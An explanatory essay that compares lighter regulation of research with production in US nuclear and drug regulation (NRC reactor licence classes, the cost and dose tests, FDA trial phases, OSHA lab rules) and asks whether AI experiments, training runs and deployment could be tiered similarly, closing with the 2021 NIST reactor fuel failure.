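# Lighter regulation of research than of production in the nuclear and drug industries, and whether AI could be tiered the same way

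## Why regulators treat research differently from production

Regulators usually apply different rules to different activities involving something dangerous. In the nuclear and drug industries, they sort these activities into tiers, each with its own regulatory duties, and researchers usually have fewer duties than companies that make electricity or medicines for sale. Developers of artificial intelligence also run experiments and sell products, but it is an open question whether governments could divide AI work in the same way.

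Reed College, a liberal arts college in Portland, Oregon, has held a licence for a nuclear reactor since 1968. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, lists the reactor's power as 250 kilowatts. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Research and Test Reactors* gives the heat output of a typical commercial power reactor as 3,000 megawatts, which is 12,000 times Reed's. Emergency plans for research reactors often need to cover only the reactor room.

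In the drug industry, too, research and production follow different rules. A chemist testing a new compound makes a little of it in glassware and may well make something else the next week. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, has a separate rule for this kind of work, *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories*. It covers workplaces that use fairly small quantities of hazardous chemicals, in containers that one person can handle easily and safely, for work that is neither part of a production process nor a simulation of one. A tablet factory makes the same product over and over, and its owner must follow the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) rules for the facilities, controls and records used in making drugs. Among much else, the owner must validate the manufacturing process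 and keep packaging separate from production.

In the drug industry, OSHA regulates laboratory work to protect chemists, while FDA regulates manufacturing to protect patients. FDA's manufacturing rules don't yet apply to a compound made only for laboratory research, because no one will take it as a medicine.

### What a licence does, and what a research reactor is for

A licence is legal permission, with conditions, to do something that the law otherwise forbids. An NRC reactor licence lets its holder run the reactor and possess the radioactive material in it. An owner who has shut a reactor down for good still needs a licence to possess the material left on site. NRC inspectors check whether the holder is meeting the conditions, and the agency can take enforcement action over violations.

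Reactor operators need individual licences, even at a college. The NRC prepares both the written exam and the hands-on operating test they must pass. A licence lasts six years and covers only one reactor, so an operator who moves to another university has to train on its reactor and pass both tests again.

Universities use research reactors for their radiation, mostly neutrons and gamma rays, and the heat is a minor by-product. Researchers aim neutrons at a metal or a protein and work out its structure from how the neutrons scatter. They also look for pollutants in soil or water at a few parts per billion and make radioactive isotopes for medicine. They irradiate the materials used in power stations to see how exposure changes them, and the NRC considers those changes when a power station applies to extend its licence. The safety of power stations therefore depends partly on work done in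 the more lightly regulated research reactors.

### From a compound to a medicine

A drug moves through a longer series of tiers. The first is discovery research, early laboratory work to find out whether a compound might be useful as a drug. According to *Step 1* of the FDA's public guide to drug development, thousands of compounds are candidates at this stage, but only a few look promising enough to pursue.

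Before giving a promising compound to people, researchers must find out whether it could cause serious harm. They do this with laboratory and animal studies, which fall under Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), the rules for conducting and recording the non-clinical safety studies that companies submit to regulators. FDA's *Step 2* lists what GLP covers, including staff, equipment, written protocols and a system of quality assurance for each study. The studies are usually not very large, but they must provide detailed information on dose and toxicity.

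The company then files an investigational new drug application (IND), which must be in effect before it tests an unapproved drug in people. The filing contains the animal data, manufacturing information, the trial plans, and any existing data on the drug in humans. FDA has 30 days to review it. If the agency objects, it can impose a clinical hold, an order to delay or stop the trial, though FDA's *Step 3* describes holds as rare.

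Trials in people come in three phases, which eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*, the online text of the federal regulation, defines mainly by what the investigators want to learn:

- Phase 1 is the first use in humans, generally in 20 to 80 people. Investigators look at what the body does with the drug and at the side effects as the dose goes up.
- Phase 2 takes in patients who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred. Investigators want to know whether the drug works and what its common short-term side effects are.
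- Phase 3 usually has from several hundred to several thousand subjects, and its purpose is to gather enough evidence to weigh the drug's benefits against its risks.

According to FDA's guide, about 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25 to 30% from phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. The company can then apply to sell the drug, for which it needs adequate data from two large controlled trials. FDA continues to monitor a drug's safety after approval.

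### The reasons for a lighter tier

The simplest reason is that research involves smaller amounts of dangerous material. A research reactor makes little heat, so it needs little or no cooling for short periods after shutdown, and many run on a very limited schedule with a limited amount of radioactive material on hand. The NRC therefore takes what regulators call a graded approach, matching the strictness of its safety requirements to the size of the hazard. It completes its inspection programme every year at research reactors of 2 megawatts or more, and every two years at smaller ones.

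The small scale of research justifies lighter rules only where the research is in fact small. The label "research reactor" covers a wide range. On the NRC's list, Idaho State University's reactor has a power of 5 watts, while the one at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Maryland has a power of 20 megawatts, four million times as much, so scale can't justify applying identical rules to both.

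Research also exposes fewer people. A chemist at the bench mainly endangers herself and her colleagues, and a phase 1 trial involves a few dozen volunteers, while an approved drug may reach millions. But each volunteer runs a risk that nobody has measured yet, so FDA never relaxed all of its oversight of phase 1. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* (1987), which rewrote the trial rules, adopted the principle that "different stages of the IND process will be regulated differently". In phase 1, the agency would review only the safety of the subjects, and would put a trial on hold only if it posed an unreasonable and significant risk to them. In later phases, it would also judge the science, and could put a trial on hold if the design was too poor to produce valid evidence.

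It is also hard to write fixed procedures for work that keeps changing. Validating a process means proving with records that it reliably makes the same product. A factory owner can do this because the process will be the same next month, but a research chemist's work changes too often. OSHA's *Occupational Exposures to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories; Chemical Hygiene Plan* (1990) therefore kept the legal limits on workers' exposure to substances but let each employer work out how to stay under them in a written plan. FDA did something similar for phase 1 trials in 1987, when it allowed investigators to change their trial plans in the light of experience without notifying the agency first.

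The fact that research can change every week is a much better argument for different rules than for fewer rules, because people have had the least time to learn the hazards of work that keeps changing. FDA came close to this view in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice and Investigational New Drugs* (2008), the rule that exempted most phase 1 drugs from its detailed factory regulations. The agency wrote that some operations in making an experimental drug may need stricter controls than routine commercial manufacture does.

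Finally, research has a public value that its price does not reflect. Idaho National Laboratory's *RRI Annual Report 2021* (2023) counts 25 reactors at 24 American universities, with fuel supplied by a federal programme. These reactors train engineers and scientists for power companies, nuclear medicine, the Defense Department and the NRC. The laboratory manages the programme and so has an interest in praising it, but the NRC does have a stake in universities being able to afford the reactors, since it hires people who trained on them. FDA made a similar argument in 1987. It estimated that its new trial rules would bring drug companies measurable savings of $4.9 million a year, and expected the larger gain to come from patients getting good drugs sooner.

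Public value is a different kind of reason from the others. When the hazard is small, lighter rules reduce safety only slightly, and there is little to argue about. But someone who appeals to public value when the hazard is large is asking other people to accept a risk for the sake of the benefit, and ought to say so. People tend to make the low-hazard and public-value arguments together, and for Reed's 250-kilowatt reactor there is no need to separate them.

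### Three kinds of sorting rule

A regulator that uses tiers needs a sorting rule, a legal test for deciding which tier an activity belongs to. Three kinds appear repeatedly in both industries.

**Sorting by purpose** means regulating work according to why someone is doing it. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023), or GLP, applies to experiments that test a substance's safety in support of an application to the agency, but not to "basic exploratory studies" of whether the substance has any potential use. Two researchers could give the same compound to the same kind of rat, and only the one studying safety for a filing would come under GLP. American reactor law also relies on purpose, with a special licence for research and development reactors that by statute carries only the minimum regulation needed. The weakness is that the regulator has to judge intentions,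 which are hard to inspect and can change after the work is under way.

**Sorting by size of hazard** means regulating an activity according to how much harm it could do. NRC puts some non-power reactors in a stricter class called testing facilities. For years that class covered any non-power reactor above 10 megawatts, so the University of Missouri's reactor, at exactly 10 megawatts, fell outside it. World Nuclear News' *NRC amends non-power reactor licensing regulations* reports that NRC has since replaced the power threshold with one based on radiation dose. A reactor now counts as a testing facility if a person at its boundary would receive more than 1 rem (a unit of dose) in a hypothetical worst-case accident. Dose is much closer to what people worry about, but it requires a calculation that experts can dispute, whereas anyone could read a reactor's power off its licence.

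OSHA ran into the same trade-off with chemicals. Its officials considered defining laboratory scale by a fixed quantity limit but rejected the idea because they thought any number would be arbitrary. Sigmann (2022), who chaired the American Chemical Society's safety committee at the time, included the passage in a mailing-list post, *Lab Standard vs HazCom*. She was responding to a question about whether a lab that makes batches for clinical trials in five- or ten-gallon containers still counts as a lab. More than thirty years after the rule came out, professionals on the list were still offering rules of thumb. A safety officer at the University of California, Los Angeles suggested five gallons but could imagine exceptions above and below that limit.

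In practice, drug trials are sorted into phases by the **number of people exposed**. FDA based its 2008 exemption for phase 1 drugs partly on the small size of these trials, which generally have no more than 80 subjects. The number is easy to check because each trial has a list of participants, all of whom have agreed to take part. Sorting this way works less well when nobody has a list of the people at risk, such as the neighbours of a reactor.

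Regulators often combine two of these tests and require an activity to pass both to qualify for the lighter tier. OSHA's definition of a laboratory combines purpose (no production) with size (containers one person can handle). In 1987 FDA exempted some studies of marketed drugs from most IND requirements, provided that the study did not raise the risk to patients and was not intended to change the drug's label.

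### The same question for AI

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers. Developers train it with a program that feeds it examples, mostly text to begin with, and adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A **frontier training run** is one that a developer intends to produce or improve one of the most capable models, and it can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers also run many small experiments to test ideas on small models before spending money on large ones.

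Much of the later training is **reinforcement learning**. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model's numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model learning to fix software may write and run code on a real computer thousands of times during training. An **evaluation** is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and it too may involve letting the model work with tools. **Internal deployment** is a developer's use of its own model for real work inside the company, such as writing its code, sometimes well before any customer can buy the model.

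Regulators could assign different duties to AI experiments, large training runs and deployment based on purpose, size of hazard or number of people exposed, but each rule quickly runs into difficulty. A rule based on purpose would put research in the lighter tier, but someone would have to decide whether a model that writes its developer's production code is being studied or used in production. A rule based on the size of the hazard could use training compute the way the NRC used megawatts, but that raises the same question of whether the number tracks the danger. A rule based on the number of people exposed would make a model with no customers look harmless. Whether it is harmless depends on the tools, networks, data and permissions it has while it runs, because a model with an open internet connection can affect people who have never heard of it.

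The physics of a 5-watt reactor limits the damage an accident could do, regardless of what its operators intend or understand. Some AI experiments surely have a similar limit, such as running a tiny model on a computer with no network connection. It is much less clear what the limit would be for a frontier model that is halfway through reinforcement learning and has access to tools, or who could check that limit.

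## How a research reactor is licensed, compared with a power reactor

Almost every civilian reactor in the United States needs an NRC licence under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, and the reactor's purpose decides which section of the act applies. Section 103 covers reactors for industrial or commercial use, such as a new power station. Section 104(c) covers reactors useful for research and development, most of which belong to universities. The NRC calls these class 103 and class 104(c) licences. Many early power reactors, however, got their licences as research under another part of section 104.

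In section 104(c), codified in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*, Congress directed the NRC to impose "only such minimum amount of regulation" as will let it protect national security and public safety and will also permit "widespread and diverse" research. Section 103 contains no such instruction.

The NRC still has to protect the public, so the instruction affects only requirements that go beyond that. If a university reactor would be safe enough without a particular review, the NRC should not require the review, even if it might do a little good. The NRC decides what counts as safe enough, which gives it a lot of discretion. The instruction covers both NIST's 20-megawatt reactor and Idaho State's 5-watt one, because both have research licences, so the NRC has to account for the difference in hazard some other way.

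### The cost test

A university may sell isotopes from its research reactor to a hospital, or charge a manufacturer to irradiate parts. To decide when a research reactor has become a business, the NRC looks at how the owner spends money. For years, a reactor needed a class 103 licence if its owner devoted more than 50 percent of the annual cost of owning and running it to making materials, products or energy for sale, or to selling services. Research, education and training never counted towards the 50 percent, even when a customer paid for them.

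The NRC's *Cost Expenditure Criteria for Research and Development Utilization Facilities* (2026) replaced this limit with two new ones on 24 April 2026. A reactor can now hold a class 104(c) licence only if no more than 75 percent of its annual cost goes to selling energy and other services, and no more than 50 percent goes to selling energy alone. The old 50 percent test now applies only to what the law calls production facilities, such as plants that reprocess nuclear fuel.

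Suppose a university devotes 40 percent of its reactor's annual cost to making isotopes for sale, 30 percent to producing energy for sale, and 30 percent to teaching. Under the old test the reactor was commercial, because 70 percent of its cost went to commercial work. Under the new test it counts as research, because that 70 percent is below the overall limit of 75 percent and the 30 percent for energy is below the separate limit of 50 percent.

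Now suppose the university raises the energy share to 55 percent, cuts isotopes to 15 percent and leaves teaching at 30 percent. Commercial work still accounts for 70 percent of the cost, but the energy share is now over its own limit, so the university needs a class 103 licence.

The example counts isotope sales as a service. The old test listed materials and products, while the new one lists only energy and "nonenergy services", so an owner might argue that isotopes are goods and shouldn't count. Under that reading, a reactor could sell far more and still qualify as a research reactor.

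The test measures the share of a reactor's costs that the owner devotes to commercial work, so an owner doesn't lose research status because a product sells well. Congress adopted this wording in 2024 to replace a 2019 version, which limited the share of costs that the owner could recover through sales. Suppose a reactor costs $2 million a year, and the owner spends $1 million of that making isotopes and sells them for $1.6 million. Sales recover 80 percent of the costs, so the reactor fails the 2019 test. It passes the current test because 50 percent of its costs are devoted to commercial work.

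When a reactor irradiates a customer's samples while students take readings in the control room, both activities use the same fuel and crew, and there is no obvious formula for dividing the cost between them. The NRC expects owners to update their internal accounting guidelines, so the boundary between the two classes depends partly on bookkeeping.

The 2026 change will probably have little effect at first. The agency estimated total savings of about $44,000, mostly from exemption requests that the 32 existing class 104(c) licensees would no longer need to file, and it expects no new applicants. But the change in principle is fairly large. Congress said in 2019 that its purpose was to encourage private investment in research and test reactors, and as a result a reactor can now have a research licence when only a quarter of its costs go to research or teaching.

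The cost test does not depend on how dangerous the reactor is. When the university in the example sold more energy and fewer isotopes, it could have kept running the same core at the same power with the same fuel, but it would still have taken on several new duties. Owners of commercial reactors need a review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, and a mandatory hearing, held even if nobody objects to the application. Their licences last at most 40 years.

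Small commercial facilities can end up worse off than either universities or power companies. In *Comments of Chairman Kristine L. Svinicki on SECY-19-0062* (2020), the NRC's then chairman pointed out that they don't benefit from the "minimum amount" instruction, because it applies to section 104 licences. In practice they also lacked the protection of the backfit rule, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on facilities that already have licences. Companies planning to make medical isotopes were in this position. Svinicki proposed bringing commercial non-power facilities under the backfit rule. The NRC left the question open in its 2024 final rule and promised to settle it separately.

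Sorting reactors by purpose can impose commercial duties on a company that has a small reactor and a product to sell, even though its hazard is much like a university's. The company also lacks some of the protections that power companies have negotiated over decades.

### Why power matters

A reactor's size matters mostly because the reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Operators can end the chain reaction in seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, but they cannot stop the radioactive fragments of split atoms from decaying and giving off heat. Just after shutdown, this **decay heat** is about 6.5 percent of the power at which the reactor was running.

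Just after shutdown, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat equal to about 6.5 percent of a reactor's full thermal power. That is 65 kilowatts in a 1-megawatt research reactor, about as much as 30 electric kettles, and 195 megawatts in a 3,000-megawatt power reactor, enough to melt the fuel if cooling fails for long.

Decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly. A standard approximation, the Way-Wigner formula, gives decay heat as a fraction of running power:

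P / P₀ ≈ 0.066 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

Here t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T is the number of seconds the reactor had been running. For a reactor that ran continuously for a year, the formula gives about 1.1 percent of its operating power one hour after shutdown and about 0.5 percent after one day. After one day, the 1-megawatt reactor is still producing about 5 kilowatts, and the 3,000-megawatt one about 14 megawatts.

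If the small reactor sits in a pool of 50,000 litres and no heat escapes, the water warms by less than 3 degrees Celsius in the first day after shutdown. In the same day the large reactor releases enough heat to boil away roughly 600 tonnes of water, so its operators need pumps, backup power and a water supply that will keep working through whatever caused the shutdown.

Decay heat also depends on the running time T. Many university reactors run for a few hours and then stop. For a four-hour run, the formula gives decay heat of about 0.35 percent of full power an hour after shutdown, a third of the figure for a reactor that ran all year. A university reactor on a light schedule is therefore less hazardous than its licensed power suggests.

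In its December 2024 rule on licence renewal, the NRC (2024) counted 30 operating facilities, other than testing facilities, with research or medical licences. In 26 of them, the core sits in a tank or pool of water that carries the decay heat away without pumps. The agency requires only two of those 26 to have an emergency cooling system, and those two need it only for a limited time after shutdown, until air is enough to cool the core.

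### From megawatts to dose

A reactor's power is a good rough guide to its hazard, but it doesn't reflect engineering that reduces the hazard. Two 10-megawatt reactors can differ in their fuel, their buildings, and the number of barriers between the fuel and people nearby. The NRC's old 10-megawatt threshold for testing facilities did not account for these differences.

The switch from power to dose came from a public comment. NIST owns the only operating reactor that the NRC regulates as a testing facility, the stricter class. It asked the agency to replace the "arbitrary" power threshold with the result of each reactor's accident analysis. NIST had an obvious interest in the change, but it also had a good argument. The NRC acknowledged that nobody had explicitly documented the technical basis for the 10-megawatt threshold, or for the lower 1-megawatt threshold that applied to reactors with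 certain design features.

The new threshold is a dose of 1 rem over the course of an accident. The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources. The NRC can also classify a reactor as a testing facility if it decides that the design, operation or use makes it risky enough. This means a calculated dose below the threshold doesn't guarantee the lighter tier, but it also brings back some of the judgement that the threshold was supposed to remove.

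The NRC chose 1 rem because the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines begin to recommend at that dose that people stay indoors or leave. If the worst credible accident stays below 1 rem, neighbours don't need to do either. Since 1994 the NRC had compared accident doses from research reactors with 0.1 rem, its yearly limit for members of the public during normal operation, although an appeal board had decided in 1972, in a case about Columbia University's reactor, that the normal limits (0.5 rem at the time) were too strict a test for accidents. The NRC considered the figure for testing facilities, 25 rem to the whole body, too high for smaller reactors.

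The 2024 rule therefore relaxed the accident criterion for research reactors by a factor of ten, but that criterion is still 25 times stricter than the one for testing facilities. The reactors with the lightest duties have to show the smallest accident consequences. The NRC can justify requiring less paperwork, fewer reviews and a smaller emergency plan largely because the owner has already shown, with calculations the agency can check, that an accident would do little harm to anyone outside the site.

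The regulation requires the owner to calculate the dose from a postulated accident "including consideration of experiments", so an owner can't qualify for the lighter tier by analyzing the reactor without experiments and then put something dangerous in the core. The NRC extended the rule to cover radiation that reaches people directly from an unshielded source as well as radioactive material that escapes.

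A reactor above the threshold is a testing facility, and its rules resemble those for commercial plants. The owner must meet the NRC's siting rules, have the application reviewed by the advisory committee and keep renewing the licence. The NRC must also prepare a full environmental impact statement. NIST's reactor, where fuel overheated in an accident in 2021, is still classed as a testing facility.

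### Licences that no longer expire

The 2024 rule's most visible change is to remove the end date from research reactor licences. Before then, a licence could run for at most 40 years, and the NRC usually renewed it for 20. Renewal was an administrative formality until the mid-1970s, when the agency began to review renewal applications as thoroughly as applications for new licences.

The renewal system worked poorly. The NRC suspended research reactor renewals for several years after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and postponed many again after the attacks of September 2001. A reactor whose owner had applied in time could keep running on its old licence until the NRC decided, and some did so for many years. The agency's commissioners complained about both the backlog and the burden of the process.

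University owners had little capacity to speed up licensing. According to the NRC, a low-power facility might have one part-time employee, and a larger one four or five full-time staff, who handled licensing on top of their normal jobs. A safety analysis report describes the reactor and its possible accidents, and some of those submitted with applications did not match the reactor as it was at the time. Owners only had to submit a new report at renewal, perhaps 20 years after the last, and by then the people who wrote the old one had often left.

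In 2009 the NRC began to use a lighter review when renewing the licences of small reactors. According to its *Non-Power Reactor (NPR) License Renewal Rulemaking* (2012), reviews of reactors below 2 megawatts, which were 26 of the 31 then operating, concentrated on the reactor's design and operation, the accident analysis and the technical specifications, and relied on earlier NRC decisions where they could. Reactors of 2 megawatts or more still got a full review. The document also set out several long-term options, including two that would replace licence terms with either periodic safety reviews or more inspections.

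The agency eventually abolished the terms and required every owner to submit an updated safety report at least every five years. It reasoned that the reactors pose a low radiological risk, have few problems with ageing and change slowly. The main parts that age are the instruments and the metal cladding around the fuel. Owners inspect the fuel regularly, and the NRC has found that instrument failures shut the reactor down automatically. The reactors change so slowly that all non-power licensees together request only about five licence amendments a year.

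A research reactor's licence no longer expires if the reactor has already passed a renewal under the NRC's 1996 guidance. Other research reactors must renew once more to keep running, and then their licences won't expire either. Testing facilities and commercial reactors keep their fixed terms. They must now apply for renewal two years before their licences expire, instead of 30 days, to keep running while they wait for a decision.

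The savings are modest. The average facility saves $78,000 to $166,000 over 20 years, or about $4,000 to $8,000 a year, and the NRC saves $12 million in total over the same period. But the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* estimated that commercial non-power facilities and NIST would pay more than before, because they have to file the updates and still go through renewal.

The strongest objection to the change is that renewal set a fixed date when the owner had to justify keeping the reactor running. Now the licence stays in force unless the NRC finds a problem and changes, suspends or revokes it. Members of the public also lose a regular chance to intervene, though they can read the updated reports and petition the NRC to act.

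The old renewals had become a weak safeguard, because they happened only once in 20 years and the NRC could postpone them for several more while the reactor ran. A report every five years gives the NRC a more recent description of the reactor and forces the owner to keep that description up to date. Whether this is enough depends on inspectors reading the reports carefully, because the NRC no longer has a renewal to decide. This seems a reasonable trade for a reactor that can't do much harm to people nearby, but it would be a much worse one for a more dangerous reactor.

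### The two classes side by side

The table compares an ordinary research reactor with a large power reactor. A testing facility is somewhere in between.

| | Research reactor (class 104(c)) | Power reactor (class 103) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee review | Not required | Required |
| Mandatory hearing | No | Yes |
| Licence term | No end date, once the owner has passed a modern renewal | At most 40 years, then renewal |
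| Emergency planning | Often only the reactor room | Zones of about 10 miles for airborne release and 50 miles for food and water |
| Staff | From one part-time employee to four or five full-time | Several hundred, with a minimum operating crew on every shift |
| Inspection | Every year at 2 megawatts or more, every two years below that | Inspectors based at the plant, plus visiting teams |
| Annual fee | None for reactors owned by the federal government or a state | Every plant pays |

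Most of the differences in the table follow from the size of the accident each reactor could have. A 10-mile emergency zone would be unnecessary around a reactor whose worst accident would give a neighbour less than 1 rem. At some universities, resident inspectors would outnumber the reactor staff. The hearing and the advisory committee depend instead on whether the licence is commercial, so even a small commercial reactor gets them.

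The entry in the fee row depends on who owns the reactor. In 1990 Congress exempted government-owned research reactors from annual fees by law, using its own definition of "research reactor." The NRC changed its general definition in 2024 but left the one in the fee exemption alone because it had no authority to alter it. The two definitions can therefore differ slightly, and a reactor could in principle be a research reactor for one purpose and not for another.

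The rules for commercial reactors, in the right-hand column, are changing quickly. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and much of the rewriting reduces duties on commercial reactors. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed overhauling the rules for almost every stage of a power plant's life. This would allow licence renewals of 40 years instead of 20, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. Another proposal could let the agency issue an operating licence for a very small reactor within six months to a year of accepting the application, according to E&E News' *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*. A separate final rule made it easier for the NRC to use earlier authorisations by the Department of Energy or the Department of War when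 it reviews commercial applications based on the same designs.

The advisory committee's role is also shrinking. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that limits the committee to reviews the NRC thinks the law requires and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer automatically review licence renewal applications. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections.

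The NRC is also shortening hearings, but only contested ones, in which an opponent challenges an application. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the agency now sorts these into three tracks by complexity. An application for a new commercial reactor usually goes on the slowest track, scheduled for 18 months, while most renewals and amendments go on a 12-month track.

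The gap between research and production is therefore narrowing as the rules for production get lighter. In the microreactor proposal, for example, the NRC justifies the faster process by the reactors' low risk, not by any claim that they are for research. If the agency finishes this work, small commercial reactors may get a lighter tier of regulation of their own, and the cost test will matter less.

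### How a new experiment gets approved

Researchers often want to put something new into the core, such as a metal sample, a capsule of gas, or a device that nobody has used in a reactor before. The NRC approves a set of limits in advance and leaves the people at the reactor to decide whether each experiment fits within them. If it had to approve every experiment, it would hold up the research that Congress told it to permit.

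The licence includes **technical specifications**, which set limits and requirements such as the maximum power, the instruments that must be working, and how often staff must test them. If a research reactor needs emergency cooling, for instance, its operators may not start the reactor until they have checked that the cooling system works. Only the NRC can change the technical specifications, and breaking them violates the licence.

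The specifications also limit how much an experiment may affect the chain reaction. **Reactivity** measures how far a reactor is from a steady state. At zero reactivity, each generation of neutrons exactly replaces the one before, so the power stays constant. The power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Anything placed in the core can change the reactivity, usually by absorbing neutrons.

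Suppose a researcher lowers a sample that absorbs neutrons well into the core, and the operators pull the control rods out slightly to keep the power steady. If the sample then falls out, the rods are too far out for a core without it, and the power climbs. How fast it climbs depends on **delayed neutrons**, the small fraction of neutrons (under 1 percent in uranium fuel) that decaying fragments release seconds or minutes after the atoms split. They slow the chain reaction enough for people and machines to control it. With enough positive reactivity, the chain reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply many times within a second. Engineers call that amount of reactivity one dollar.

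The technical specifications therefore cap the reactivity of each experiment, and of all the experiments in the core together. If the cap for a movable sample is below one dollar of reactivity, losing the sample can't by itself push a steady reactor beyond the operators' control. The limit doesn't depend on the experiment's purpose or on anyone foreseeing how the sample would come loose, so it also works for experiments that nobody had thought of when the NRC approved the limit.

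The next check is a local safety committee, which usually includes radiation safety staff and scientists who don't run the reactor. The committee reviews new kinds of experiment and proposed changes to the facility, and it audits the operators' work. NRC inspectors then look more at how the committee and the experiment reviews are working than at each experiment.

The last step is a legal test in the NRC's regulations, known by its section number, **10 CFR 50.59**. It applies to power reactors and research reactors alike, and it determines when the owner needs the NRC's approval for a change, test or experiment. A change to the technical specifications always needs approval. Otherwise the owner compares the proposal with the safety analysis report and has to ask the NRC first if any of the following is true:

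- It would more than minimally increase how often an accident happens, or how likely safety equipment is to fail.
- It would more than minimally increase the harm from an accident or from an equipment failure.
- It could cause a kind of accident, or a kind of failure, that the report does not cover.
- It would push a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding, past its design limit.
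- It would replace a method of calculation that the report relies on with a different one.

If none of these is true, the owner can go ahead, keeping a written record of the reasoning. The NRC found that a non-power facility carries out about five such evaluations a year. Together, the roughly 30 operating facilities carry out about 150 evaluations a year and request about five licence amendments, so the people at the reactors settle almost all of the questions themselves.

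This arrangement has two weak points. At a small facility, the same few people may want the experiment, run the reactor and assess the risk, and the committee is the only local check on them. The test also depends on an accurate safety report, because every part of it compares the proposal with that report. If the report describes the reactor as it was 15 years ago, a careful evaluator can follow every step correctly and still miss a possible accident. The five-year updates that the NRC introduced in 2024 were mostly a replacement for license renewal, but they may do more good by keeping the report current.

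The phrase "more than minimally" also leaves much to judgement. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* reports that the overhaul proposed in 2026 would let power plant owners use numerical estimates of risk to show that an increase is minimal. It would also let owners with an acceptable programme for checking their methods change some of them without asking first. Both changes would leave more decisions to the owners. A power company has many more analysts than a college to estimate risk, though it also has much more to lose if the estimates are wrong.

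Letting AI developers approve their own experiments in the same way would require an equivalent of the safety report, an agreed description of the system and what could go wrong with it. Without one, there would be no way to tell whether an experiment could cause "a kind of accident that the report does not cover."

### Grading the requirements without changing the licence

Other regulators distinguish between large and small reactors without a cost test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, does not license national reactors, but many governments base their rules on the safety standards it publishes. The NRC compared its system with those of the IAEA and the Departments of Energy and Defense in 2012, when it was considering how to reform licence renewal.

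The IAEA has separate standards for power plants and research reactors. It sets the same requirements for research reactors of all sizes but asks regulators to grade how they apply them. A small reactor still needs a safety analysis, a trained staff, an emergency plan and a review of experiments, but each can be shorter or simpler. The IAEA says that grading does not mean waiving a requirement. It expects regulators to consider not only power but also factors such as how much radioactive material could escape, how much reactivity someone could add and how quickly, what experiments the reactor is for, and how close people live to it. For the largest research reactors, of several tens of megawatts, the IAEA advises that some power plant requirements may be appropriate.

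An owner whose reactor is just below an American threshold has a reason to stay there. The IAEA's approach mostly removes that incentive, because a small change in the reactor should lead to a small change in the requirements. But two competent regulators using it could weigh the same factors and reach different answers. The NRC combines the two methods by sorting reactors into classes by cost and dose, then grading the requirements within a class. For example, its inspection requirements differ above and below 2 megawatts.

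Britain goes further and gives every nuclear site the same basic type of licence. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company running a power station and a university running a small reactor both need a nuclear site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation issues the licences and attaches the same 36 standard conditions to each. One requires a nuclear safety committee, and another requires the licensee to control any modification or experiment that might affect safety. These resemble the American local committee and the 50.59 test.

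Most of the British conditions require the licensee to make "adequate arrangements", and what is adequate depends on the hazard. A large power station may need a safety department and thousands of pages of analysis to meet a condition that a small reactor can meet with a short procedure and a few people. Nobody has to decide whether the work is research, and an owner who begins to sell isotopes does not change legal category. The drawback is that the licensee has to persuade the regulator what is proportionate in its case, because it cannot look up the answer by class. The same obligations also apply to the smallest operators, who have the fewest people to interpret them.

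There is little evidence on how this works for research reactors, and it is getting old. Imperial College London ran a 100-kilowatt reactor near Ascot under a site licence until it closed the reactor in 2012, and no civilian research reactor has operated in Britain since. The United States has about 30, and the NRC assigns them to classes, so a college with one part-time reactor employee does not have to argue about what is proportionate.

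## What went wrong at research reactors and in reactor experiments

In February 2021 a fuel element partly melted in the 20-megawatt reactor that NIST runs in Gaithersburg, Maryland. The NRC regulates the reactor as a testing facility, so it was already under stricter rules than any university reactor. NRC inspectors spent 13 months on the case and reconstructed the accident almost minute by minute in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022).

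### A loose fuel element

The core holds 30 fuel elements, and a latch at the top of each keeps it in place. Staff replace and rearrange the elements about eight times a year, using tools that reach down from above. At the time of the accident they couldn't see whether a latch had closed, so they checked it with the same tools.

On 4 January 2021, operators rearranged the fuel. Video shows that one element was properly latched at first, but an operator then had trouble fitting a tool onto it to check its height and probably knocked the latch loose. The height gauge was too crude to detect this.

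The reactor's technical specifications required operators to check that every element they had moved was locked in place. Two licensed operators on the evening shift tried to do this. One had never performed or trained for the check, and the other had done it once, more than two years earlier. They worked without the written procedure, turned the tool in the direction that unlocks the latch, and bypassed a clutch designed to stop them turning it that way. Their crew chief was doing another job in the control room.

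Over the next month, staff repeatedly started and stopped the cooling pumps to keep water in the cooling tower from freezing. This pushed the loose element out of the path of the cooling water, according to NIST (2022).

Operators began a normal startup on the morning of 3 February. At 9:10 they started to raise the power from 10 megawatts to 20. At about 17 megawatts the power suddenly fell to about half of the reactor's full level, though nobody had touched the controls. Half a minute later a monitor above the coolant began to detect radioactive gas. At 9:12 high radiation in the exhaust stack triggered an automatic shutdown, and the staff left the building.

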